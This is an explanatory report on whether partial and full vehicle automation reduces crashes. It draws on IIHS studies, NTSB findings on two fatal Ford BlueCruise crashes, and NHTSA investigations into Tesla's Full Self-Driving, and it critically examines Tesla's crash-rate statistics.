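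In a 1979 Indiana University study, investigators could name more than one cause for each crash. They identified human factors as a probable cause in about 93% of the crashes they examined, environmental factors in 34% and vehicle faults in 13%. These add up to 140%, so many crashes that involved human error could also have been prevented in another way.

Even if the driver was entirely at fault in every crash behind the 94% figure, automation would prevent 94% of crashes only if automated cars never made the mistakes that people make and made no new ones. An automated car has to perceive, predict and decide in the driver's place, and it can get these things wrong too.

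### Which errors would automation remove?

Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby of IIHS tried to estimate a more realistic share in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (2020). They went back to more than 5,000 crashes from the federal investigation and sorted the errors behind them into five types:

- Sensing and perceiving, such as being distracted or noticing a hazard too late.
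- Predicting, such as misjudging another car's speed or the gap in traffic.
- Planning and deciding, such as driving too fast for the conditions or following too closely.
- Execution and performance, such as steering too sharply to avoid something.
- Incapacitation, through alcohol, drugs, illness or falling asleep.

The researchers then imagined that every vehicle drove itself and had perfect sensors. They assumed that such vehicles would prevent any crash caused only by perception errors (24% of the total) and any crash with an incapacitated driver (10%), together about a third of all crashes. Most of the rest involved at least one error of prediction, planning or execution, and planning errors contributed to about 40% of all crashes. Automated cars would avoid these crashes only if their designers put safety ahead of speed and convenience, for example by making a car slow down when its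 passenger would rather hurry.

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group whose members include self-driving car companies, said the study was wrong to assume that automated cars could prevent only perception and incapacitation crashes, because companies already program their cars to obey speed limits and other traffic laws. The group said that including crashes that involved speeding and other violations raised the preventable share in the study's own data to 72%.

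The objection is reasonable, but it contradicts the study less than it seems to. IIHS had said that the other two-thirds of crashes might continue unless companies designed their cars to avoid them, and the group replied that companies were doing so. Both figures are predictions based on how people crashed, and neither includes crashes that automation might introduce, for example if a car obeys the speed limit but misjudges what a cyclist is about to do.

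A third is probably too low for deaths. The federal investigation did not cover crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., when many drivers are drunk or exhausted, and most of the crashes it covered were not fatal. In 2024, 31% of drivers in fatal crashes at night were alcohol-impaired, compared with 10% during the day.

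## How do partly automated cars fail, and what part does the driver's attention play?

A partly automated car depends on its driver to catch whatever the system misses. In each of two fatal 2024 crashes that federal investigators reconstructed, neither the system nor the driver responded to a stationary vehicle. Drivers do other things more often when partial automation is on, and the cameras that monitor their attention can fail to detect this. But inattention doesn't explain every failure. Some systems have given drivers little or no warning that glare or fog had impaired the system, and others have allegedly driven through red lights.

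### Who does what

Ford's BlueCruise divides the driving between the car and the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, describes the system in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). A forward camera and five radars detect lane lines and other vehicles. The system steers the car along the middle of its lane, holds the speed the driver has set and slows down behind slower traffic. On certain mapped highways, the driver may let go of the wheel at speeds up to 80 mph. The driver must still watch the road, notice anything the system hasn't reacted to, and brake or steer in time.

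The most serious gap is that above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told investigators that it chose this design to avoid false alarms. Sensors can mistake a road sign or an overpass for a stopped car, especially at long range, and a car that brakes suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind it. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control has limits but doesn't mention this one.

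Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, can brake for stationary vehicles at higher speeds. It acts only when the radar and camera data together indicate a hazard with high confidence. When Ford built the cars in the two crashes, US testers checked emergency braking for stopped vehicles at no more than 25 mph. From September 2029, a new federal standard will require most new vehicles to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle when traveling at up to 62 mph.

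A driver may have only a few seconds to respond to a hazard that the automation has missed. Suppose a car is moving at 75 mph, or 110 feet a second, toward a stationary vehicle on a dry road. If the driver takes two seconds to react and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to reach full force, the car travels about 240 feet before it is braking hard. It then needs about 190 feet to stop. The driver must notice the hazard from at least 430 feet away, a distance the car would cover in just under four seconds at its original speed.

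Hard braking can greatly reduce the risk of serious injury even when it starts too late to prevent a crash. The NTSB calculates that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit the stationary vehicle at about 39 mph if hard braking began 146 feet away. In a study of rear-end crashes that the NTSB cites, the probability of a serious or fatal injury was about 76% at an impact speed of 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

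### Why supervising is harder than driving

People are bad at watching for things that rarely happen. In one laboratory study that the NTSB cites, half of the driving scenes contained a hazard, and viewers detected hazards with 80% accuracy from less than half a second of video. In another, only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, and viewers given a brief look missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards. Partial automation makes the driver's job more like the second study, because the system handles ordinary traffic and rarely needs help. Lack of sleep particularly impairs this kind of watching, so a tired driver is poorly suited to supervising the system.

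Experience can lead drivers to rely too much on the system. Each time it handles a quiet, straight stretch of highway, the driver has more reason to expect that it will handle the next one. Familiarity with the system's limits doesn't reliably prevent this. The NTSB says that lack of familiarity was not a factor in any partial automation crash it has investigated. In Mountain View, California, a Tesla driver was playing a game on a phone before a fatal crash. In Williston, Florida, another Tesla driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

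Overreliance also depends on the system. In a survey by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 12% to 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their partly automated car as fully self-driving. Owners who were more comfortable doing so also reported more non-driving activities.

A driver who looks back at the road needs time to work out what is happening. Horrey and Wickens tested this in a simulator, where a hazard appeared just after the driver looked back, about 2.5 seconds from collision. Drivers who had looked at an in-car display for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and had no crashes.

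The participants in that experiment were steering for themselves, so it measures only the effect of looking away. Automation can add a further delay. The NTSB cites research by Victor and colleagues in which some drivers saw a hazard ahead but expected the car to deal with it.

### What drivers do after a month with the system

Two studies by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed drivers for about a month to see whether their habits changed. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) summarizes both.

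In the first study, 29 volunteers drove a 2017 Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which requires hands on the wheel. Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of data collection, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups by software version. All three groups did things like eating, grooming and using electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than without it.

The first two groups were more distracted while using Pilot Assist in the second half of the month than in the first, which suggests they became more complacent. The third group showed little change, but its members were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system. The researchers had recruited this group from people who did a lot of highway driving, so they couldn't tell whether the software or the selection of drivers explained the difference. Drivers also chose when to turn the system on. If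 they used it mostly in easy traffic, the road conditions may account for part of the extra distraction.

The second study gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot. At the time, Autopilot checked attention only by sensing whether the driver was applying a turning force to the wheel. If it detected none, it showed a reminder, then gave louder and more urgent warnings. If the driver still didn't respond, it stopped the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

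The drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. About half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts.

From the first week to the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how quickly they needed to nudge the wheel, and after doing so they let go again sooner than before. In the video, they also increasingly looked away from the road, took both hands off the wheel and did other things around the time of a reminder, so the fall in escalations doesn't show that they were paying more attention.

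Both samples were small, and neither study measured crashes. IIHS acknowledges that the effect on safety is hard to judge, because drivers looked away more often while the alerts got shorter. The Tesla results show that warnings can change drivers' behavior within seconds. But Autopilot rewarded drivers for moving the wheel, which they could do without paying attention.

### Which mode is on?

To supervise the system, a driver also has to know what it is doing, and many owners seem to get this wrong. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports an online survey of 1,260 people who regularly used partial automation in Ford, General Motors, Nissan or Infiniti, and Tesla vehicles. Respondents watched a video of a driver steering gently from one side of the lane to the other and said how they expected their own system to respond.

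The Ford and Nissan systems keep helping to steer during this maneuver. The General Motors and Tesla systems stop centering the car in its lane, but their owners also tended to think the system stayed on. In the Tesla, lane centering remains off until the driver turns it on again. If a driver steers around a pothole and then relaxes their grip, nothing could be steering the car.

The survey also tested whether sharing the steering encourages drivers to stay involved. Participants watched highway scenes filmed from the driver's seat and said what they would do. In one scene, they were about to pass a pickup towing a trailer whose wheels touched the lane line. In another, the pickup and trailer were weaving. Owners whose systems allow shared steering were 40% less likely than other owners to say they would pass the steady pickup hands-free, and 48% less likely when it was weaving. They were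 also 26% to 29% more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane.

Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers hesitate to intervene if doing so turns the system off, because repeatedly reactivating it is a nuisance. The explanation is plausible, but the survey recorded what people said they would do, and Nissan buyers may differ from Tesla buyers. Ford's system allows drivers to share the steering, but neither driver in the two BlueCruise crashes was actively doing so.

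### The two fatal BlueCruise crashes

At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a man was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, using Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system. He was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in his lane, on a straight, lit stretch of road with a clear view for 1,300 feet. At his speed, he had about 12 seconds, three times as long as a driver needs to react and stop. The driver of a Chevrolet ahead of him had seen the Honda and changed lanes. The Ford hit the Honda, killing its driver.

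The Ford recorded where its driver was looking. It had warned him to watch the road 29 seconds before the crash and again at 8 seconds. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each glance he looked back at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He told police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all", and later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

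Police found no sign that the Ford driver had been drinking, but the Honda's driver had a BAC of 0.326, about four times the legal limit. The NTSB could not determine why the Honda had stopped, but its driver's drunkenness may have been the cause. If so, a drunk driver in an ordinary car created a hazard that neither the Ford's partial automation nor the driver supervising it dealt with.

The second crash happened eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A 23-year-old woman driving another Mach-E, also with hands-free BlueCruise on, hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph where the limit was 45. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing outside the cars, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

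The Ford driver was drunk, with a BAC that the NTSB estimated at 0.14 to 0.19 at the time of the crash. A hospital test about three and a half hours later found 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood serum, which converts to a BAC of 0.105 when divided by 1.2. The estimate is higher because the body removes roughly 0.01 to 0.025 an hour. A separate test found THC, but the level could not show how recently the driver had used cannabis.

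She was probably using her phone as well. A camera image from two seconds before impact shows her facing forward, with her left hand around a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Phone records rule out a call or an ordinary text message at that moment. Investigators never had access to the phone, so they could not check whether she was using an app.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
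|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph (work zone) |
| Sight line to the stopped vehicle | 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds | At least 524 feet, or 5 seconds |
| Last warning to watch the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Where the driver was looking in the last 5 seconds | At the road for about 1 second | Toward the windshield throughout, probably at a phone |
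| Braking or evasive steering, by driver or car | None | None |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

The Ford driver in Philadelphia may have had less than five seconds to respond. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford in the same lane swerved around the stopped cars shortly before the crash. It may have blocked the driver's view for part of the five seconds, but the Ford stored only two seconds of sensor data from before impact, too little to tell. At 45 mph, the driver would have had 7.9 seconds with the same sight line.

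Those two seconds do show how the car failed to respond. Its sensors first tracked a moving vehicle, probably the Genesis, as it left the lane. They detected the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence score of 0, when emergency braking requires a score of 5. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help.

Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect the current generation of emergency braking to act in conditions like these. It cited difficulties such as darkness, high speed, a stationary vehicle and other cars maneuvering nearby, most of which were present in both crashes. The company said it balanced missed hazards against false alarms in a way consistent with the rest of the industry. Ford tells drivers in its manual, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times."

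The NTSB found that the probable cause of each crash was the driver's failure to respond to the stationary vehicle. It attributed the San Antonio driver's failure to distraction, likely by the navigation system, which stemmed from the driver's overreliance on BlueCruise and disengagement from driving. The car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed to that crash, as did the Honda's position in the lane.

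The NTSB blamed the Philadelphia crash on the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and on distraction, likely by a phone. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on Ford's BlueCruise system and misuse of it. Speeding contributed to the crash, as did Ford's design, which lets BlueCruise run without the feature that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit. Even with that feature on, a driver can set the cruise speed up to 20 mph over the limit.

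The NTSB interviewed neither driver, so its finding of overreliance is an inference. The evidence is stronger for San Antonio, where the driver had owned the car from new, had driven it nearly 12,000 miles and evidently understood the system, yet kept looking away after two warnings. In Philadelphia, investigators couldn't determine how well the driver knew BlueCruise. Someone that drunk who was using a phone at 72 mph might well have crashed in an ordinary car too, although BlueCruise may have made the phone easier to use by keeping the car in its lane.

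### How the monitoring system missed both drivers

In both crashes, Ford's driver monitoring system classed the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds before the crash. The system uses a camera on the steering column to estimate where the driver is looking. If the driver looks away from the road ahead for five seconds straight, the system warns them. If they still don't look back, the warnings become more urgent and the car eventually slows to about 6 mph or stops.

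A 0.2-second glance at the road resets the five-second timer. A driver could therefore repeatedly look away for almost five seconds and glance back, spending about 96% of the time looking elsewhere without triggering a warning. The San Antonio driver's longest look at the screen in the final five seconds lasted 1.6 seconds, so the timer never came close to its limit.

Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating program, has a stricter standard. To earn its top ratings, a car must also warn drivers whose glances away from the road total 10 seconds in any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so a system that met this standard should have detected the pattern. But another warning might not have been enough, since he had already received two and gone back to the screen.

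The Philadelphia case showed a different weakness in driver monitoring. Investigators put a test driver in another Mach-E, matched the seat, wheel and arm positions to those of the Philadelphia driver, and asked the test driver to look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The system recorded the driver as looking through the windshield every time, whether the phone was upright or sideways. The camera faces the driver from below the top of the wheel, so it could not capture a phone held between the wheel and the windshield. Euro NCAP requires systems to detect phones held near the top of the wheel.

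Ford's camera checks only for distraction. A separate feature checks the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it doesn't work when BlueCruise is steering, which is also when the driver has less to do. Neither feature can detect drunkenness, and a federal rule requiring new cars to detect it is overdue.

BlueCruise had these weaknesses even though it was one of the better systems. According to the NTSB, IIHS and Consumer Reports had both rated it favorably against its competitors. The NTSB also calls Ford's use of a camera an improvement on systems that rely only on a steering-wheel sensor, and approves of Ford's decision to limit hands-free driving to mapped highways.

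The NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars warn drivers about repeated short glances away from the road and distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone. Drivers can currently use BlueCruise with emergency braking turned off, and the NTSB asked Ford to prevent this, though neither driver had turned it off. The NTSB thinks that better monitoring will not be enough, and that manufacturers should design systems that keep the driver involved.

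### Failures of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving is only partial automation, and the driver must supervise it. When a car equipped with the system crashes, the system is not necessarily the cause. In Texas, a Tesla Model 3 hit a family's house and killed a 76-year-old woman. NTSB investigators found that the driver had overridden the automation by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). Law360 calls the system Autopilot in its headline, but Campbell (2026) identifies it as Full Self-Driving in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*.

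Two NHTSA investigations concern possible failures of the system itself, the first of them in poor visibility. Full Self-Driving relies entirely on cameras because Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021. Glare, fog or airborne dust can make it hard for the cameras to detect what is ahead, so Tesla added software to recognize this and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which that software may have failed.

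In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect that conditions had impaired its cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Attentive drivers could still have prevented some of these crashes if they could see well enough through the glare or fog that affected the cameras. But NHTSA says in a July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that the drivers may not have known the system was impaired or that they needed to intervene. Even when drivers notice glare or fog, they can't easily tell how much of the road the cameras are missing.

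Tesla began developing an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. The update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes, according to Tesla's analysis. Tesla has said publicly that a new way of processing camera data eliminates the problem with glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had introduced that change or which cars had it.

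That month, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA (2026) also planned to examine six more recent incidents that may be related. If the agency finds a safety defect and Tesla does not recall the cars, a panel would consider whether to force a recall, as Marquette (2026) explains in *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

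The investigation was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA asked Tesla for test results, details of each crash and the miles driven in each mode. NHTSA also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system.

NHTSA opened the second investigation, into traffic violations, in October 2025. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles, according to the agency's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). In the Chinese news agency Xinhua's account, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports of cars running red lights, driving on the wrong side of the road and committing other violations. Fourteen of the reports involved crashes, which injured 23 people. In six cases, a Tesla reportedly entered an intersection on a red light and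 collided with another vehicle.

In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla how Full Self-Driving detects and responds to traffic signals, signs and lane markings (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). By then, the agency had identified at least 80 alleged traffic violations, according to 32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla’s FSD after 80 traffic-law violations*. Most came from owners' complaints. Without the number of miles driven, these reports can't show whether the system runs red lights more often than people do.

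Red lights are hard to supervise even for a driver who is watching, because the car's mistake isn't obvious until it should have started braking. A car that approaches a red light at 40 mph and brakes gently, at 0.3 g, needs to start braking about 180 feet from the stop line. If the driver waits until that point to see whether the car will slow down, and then takes two seconds to react, the car will travel about 180 feet before it stops, even with the brakes fully on. A driver who reacts in one second has less than a second to spare.

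## Do partly automated cars crash less often?

Studies of Nissan and BMW cars found no convincing evidence that adding partial automation to emergency braking and similar features prevents more crashes. However, these studies cover early systems. Tesla reports that cars using its newer Full Self-Driving have far fewer serious collisions per mile than Teslas that people drive themselves. Differences in road type explain part of that gap, and differences in drivers, cars and conditions could explain much of the rest. None of this research shows whether a drunk, texting or tired driver is safer with partial automation on.

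### Insurance claims for Nissans and BMWs

Cars with partial automation usually have crash avoidance features too, so a fair test of partial automation compares cars that have both with cars that have only crash avoidance features. Partial automation works continuously, using adaptive cruise control to keep a gap to the car ahead and lane centering to steer. Among the crash avoidance features, automatic emergency braking acts only when a collision is imminent, and lane departure prevention steers only when the car drifts out of its lane.

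In 2021, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organization, compared insurance claims for Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 with and without driver-assistance features (summarized in IIHS, 2024). Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than those without. Adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, brought no further reduction.

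BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017 with collision warning and emergency braking had 13% fewer of these claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Adding BMW's partial automation, Driving Assistant Plus, brought no statistically significant further reduction. The benefit from adaptive cruise control is also doubtful, because BMWs that had it also had better emergency braking, which used a camera as well as radar and worked at higher speeds.

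Insurance claims data can show only roughly whether partly automated cars crash less often. They don't record the type of road or whether the system was on, and they include many low-speed bumps that a highway system could never prevent.

### The Nissan benefit that appeared on the wrong roads

In *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), Cicchino, a researcher at IIHS, studied police-reported crashes of the same models in 17 US states to find out whether partial automation had a benefit that the claims data didn't show. Cicchino counted only crashes in which the car hit the vehicle ahead or unintentionally left its lane, because partial automation might prevent these. The analysis used mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for state, model year and the driver's age and gender.

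The table compares cars with partial automation to cars with only the relevant crash avoidance feature. A rate ratio of 0.74 means 26% fewer crashes per mile.

| Car and type of crash | Where | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue, hitting the vehicle ahead | Freeways | 0.74 | 0.55–1.00 |
| Rogue, hitting the vehicle ahead | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less | 0.57 | 0.41–0.80 |
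| Rogue, leaving the lane | Freeways | 0.75 | 0.56–1.00 |
| Rogue, leaving the lane | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less | 0.69 | 0.51–0.93 |
| BMW, leaving the lane | Freeways | 0.89 | 0.68–1.17 |

On freeways, cars with Nissan's system had about a quarter fewer crashes of both types. The reduction was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use partial automation. Below 37 mph, Nissan's lane centering works only when the car is following another vehicle. So something else about these cars or their owners probably accounts for much of the difference.

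Better headlights are one possible explanation. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights, and the gap in lane departures was widest in the dark. Other IIHS research found that headlights rated acceptable reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15% compared with those rated poor. Headlights matter less for avoiding the vehicle ahead, because its tail lights are visible anyway. ProPILOT Assist was an optional extra, and the people who paid for it may also have been more careful drivers.

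Cicchino had only total mileage for each group of cars, which weakens the slow-road check. If owners of ProPILOT Assist did more of their driving on freeways, they would have fewer crashes on slow roads because they drove on them less. The study would then understate the system's benefit on freeways. But for this to explain the whole 43% gap in collisions with the vehicle ahead, they would have to drive a 43% smaller share of their miles on slow roads than other owners, which seems unlikely.

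These results don't prove that partial automation has no effect, because the study compared cars that had the system with cars that didn't, whether or not the driver turned it on. In one trial, drivers used Volvo's system for only 8% to 20% of their freeway miles, depending on the version. If a system halved the risk of a crash while it was on, and drivers used it for 20% of their freeway miles, freeway crashes would fall by only 10%. The Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had just 73 freeway collisions with a vehicle ahead, too few to detect a change that small.

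Low use also limits the benefit of these systems. Cicchino estimates that the types of crash they might prevent on interstate highways made up only 6% of US police-reported crashes in 2021. Emergency braking and lane departure prevention already prevent some of those crashes.

### What emergency braking achieves

The evidence for automatic emergency braking is much stronger. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking hit the vehicle ahead 49% less often on freeways than Rogues with neither (rate ratio 0.51, interval 0.36 to 0.71). Studies of several manufacturers' cars found reductions of 49% to 50% across all roads. Most drivers leave emergency braking on all the time, so it can help on every trip.

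Lane departure prevention has a smaller effect. Cicchino found reductions of 9% for BMWs and 11% for Rogues, neither statistically significant, though earlier US studies reported similar figures. Harkey, the president of IIHS, puts partial automation in a different class from both systems, calling it "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

That judgment is based mainly on systems in cars that are now 7 to 13 years old. Cicchino also cites a 2022 study of General Motors' Super Cruise, which found no meaningful difference in crash risk between cars with and without it. IIHS accepts that newer systems may be more effective, and Tesla publishes crash rates for one of them.

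### Tesla's case for Full Self-Driving

Tesla calls a collision "major" if it sets off an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset. In early 2026 the company published these North American figures for the previous 12 months, as Teslarati and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* report:

| | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Full Self-Driving on | 5.30 million |
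| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2.18 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without active safety features | 0.86 million |
| Tesla's estimate of the US average | 0.66 million |

By these figures, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving goes eight times as far between major collisions as the average US vehicle. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critic of Tesla who writes as Motorhead (2026) says the company was claiming a ninefold difference by November 2026.

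Teslas with active safety features, such as emergency braking, go 3.3 times as far between crashes as the US average even when people drive them manually. Full Self-Driving therefore accounts for at most the remaining factor of 2.4 in the eightfold gap.

The comparison with the US average is also uneven. Tesla estimated that average from a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing, and counted every vehicle involved. If two cars collide and one has to be towed while the other only has a dented bumper, both count toward the US average. A Tesla with the same dent would count as having a major collision only if its own airbags or other restraints went off. Some errors make Tesla look worse instead, since the federal sample leaves out crashes that nobody reported to the police.

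In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman calls Tesla's report "marketing puffery" and objects that it compares Full Self-Driving with much older cars, different drivers and a different mix of roads. Tesla answers some of these objections by comparing Full Self-Driving with manually driven Teslas, which it considers the most direct and valid comparison. This comparison is worth testing because the cars come from the same manufacturer and the same equipment records their collisions.

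### How more highway miles lower a crash rate

Highways have fewer serious collisions per mile than city streets, partly because they have no intersections. Drivers use Full Self-Driving disproportionately on highways. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting approval of the system in Europe, breaks down its North American data for January to October 2025 by type of road. The figures for manual driving are for Teslas with active safety features.

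| Road | Major collisions per million miles, Full Self-Driving | Major collisions per million miles, manual | Share of Full Self-Driving miles | Share of manual miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 63% | 46% |
| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.459 | 11% | 10% |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 22% | 33% |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | 4% | 11% |
| All roads | 0.20 | 0.51 | 100% | 100% |

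On all roads together, the collision rate for manual driving is about 2.5 times the rate for Full Self-Driving. If manual drivers kept the same collision rate on each type of road but spread their miles as Full Self-Driving users do, their overall rate would be (0.631 × 0.213) + (0.105 × 0.459) + (0.221 × 0.760) + (0.043 × 0.999), or 0.39 per million miles. That is a 22% drop, due entirely to the different mix of roads. The manual rate would then be 2.0 times the Full Self-Driving rate.

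The distortion is probably larger for Autopilot, Tesla's older system. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per 993,000 miles without it, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. Neither figure is adjusted for road type. When the researcher Noah Goodall adjusted earlier Autopilot figures for the amount of freeway driving, the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported, according to Cicchino's summary of his paper.

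### What could explain the remaining gap

After the adjustment for road type, manually driven Teslas still have about twice as many major collisions per mile as those using Full Self-Driving. This comparison is the strongest part of Tesla's case, because Full Self-Driving had a lower rate on all four types of road, by 40% to 69% on city and other non-highway roads and by 45% on highways. The company says it spent several months checking the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

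Tesla's collision rate was also lower with Full Self-Driving in Europe. From April to July 2026, Tesla recorded no collisions in 26.0 million highway miles with Full Self-Driving and 88 in 266.8 million miles of manual driving, according to EVWire (2026). At the manual rate, there would have been between eight and nine collisions in 26.0 million miles, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

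A bigger concern than chance is that drivers decide when to turn the system on. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet data don't control for traffic, weather, road surface, time of day or the complexity of the situation. If people switch to manual driving in heavy rain or a confusing construction zone, more of the dangerous miles are driven manually.

Tesla doesn't adjust its rates for driver age either. In Cicchino's study, Rogue drivers under 25 hit the vehicle ahead on freeways about 2.5 times as often per mile as those aged 25 to 64, while those 65 and over did so half as often. In a hypothetical case where drivers under 25 account for 10% of manual miles and no Full Self-Driving miles, that difference alone would make the manual rate about 15% higher.

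The Full Self-Driving figures also cover only cars with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer onboard computer, while the manual group includes older cars. Newer cars may have better emergency braking, whether a person or the software is driving.

Each of these differences might have a modest effect, but the effects multiply. If easier conditions, safer drivers and newer cars each reduced the collision rate by 20%, together they would reduce it to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of the manual rate, which would be enough to account for the whole remaining gap. Nobody outside Tesla has the data to measure these effects. Tesla could narrow the uncertainty by comparing the same drivers in the same cars, with the system on and off, at similar hours and in similar weather.

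Drivers who take over just before a crash are a smaller problem. Tesla attributes a collision to Full Self-Driving if the system was on in the last five seconds, so the crash still counts against the system if the driver grabs the wheel at the last moment. A driver who took over six seconds before impact would count as driving manually, even if the system had created the danger. More importantly, many of the mistakes that drivers correct never lead to a collision. The low crash rate therefore reflects the system and its supervisor together, and can't show how the system would do with a supervisor who wasn't paying attention.

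Tesla's definition of a collision could also exclude crashes that kill pedestrians. Its "minor" category requires the car's speed to change by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A two-tonne car that hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h slows by only about 2 km/h from the impact itself, so the crash could fall outside both categories. This applies equally to manual driving.

An attentive driver using Full Self-Driving may well have fewer serious collisions than the same driver would without it. Tesla's data are consistent with a substantial benefit, a small one, or none.

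### What federal crash reports can and cannot show

Under NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021, companies must report a crash to the agency if partial automation was on within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. NHTSA has since amended the order.

Tesla accounts for about 85% of these reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). Ford filed 35 between July 2021 and December 2025. These totals can't show whose system is safer without mileage data. Lambert thinks Teslas probably cover more miles with driver assistance than any other manufacturer's cars.

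Companies also differ in how they find out about crashes, and those that learn of more crashes will look worse. Of Ford's 35 reports, 16 began with the driver or the driver's representative, and only two list data sent by the car as the source. Ford's cars don't transmit whether an airbag has gone off. The NTSB found discrepancies among manufacturers in the number and sources of reports, and concluded that NHTSA's data are probably incomplete.

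Even Tesla's crash data is incomplete. In April 2024, NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot and noted that Tesla's cars mostly sent crash data only when an airbag or similar device went off, which happens in about 18% of police-reported crashes. The investigation reviewed 956 crashes involving Autopilot and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of the system had apparently played a part.

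Lambert found that Tesla withholds the description of what happened in 99.9% of its crash reports, along with the software version and whether the road was one the system was designed for. Tesla treats these details as confidential business information. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their descriptions.

Lambert has been matching Tesla's reports to local news stories by place, time and vehicle. On August 22, 2026, a Tesla Model Y ran off Route 55 in Vineland, New Jersey, crossed the median and hit an oncoming SUV, killing its driver. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, found that Tesla's report lists the automation as "Verified Engaged". Under the 30-second rule, a crash can qualify even if the driver had already taken over, so this entry alone doesn't establish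 who or what steered the car off the road.

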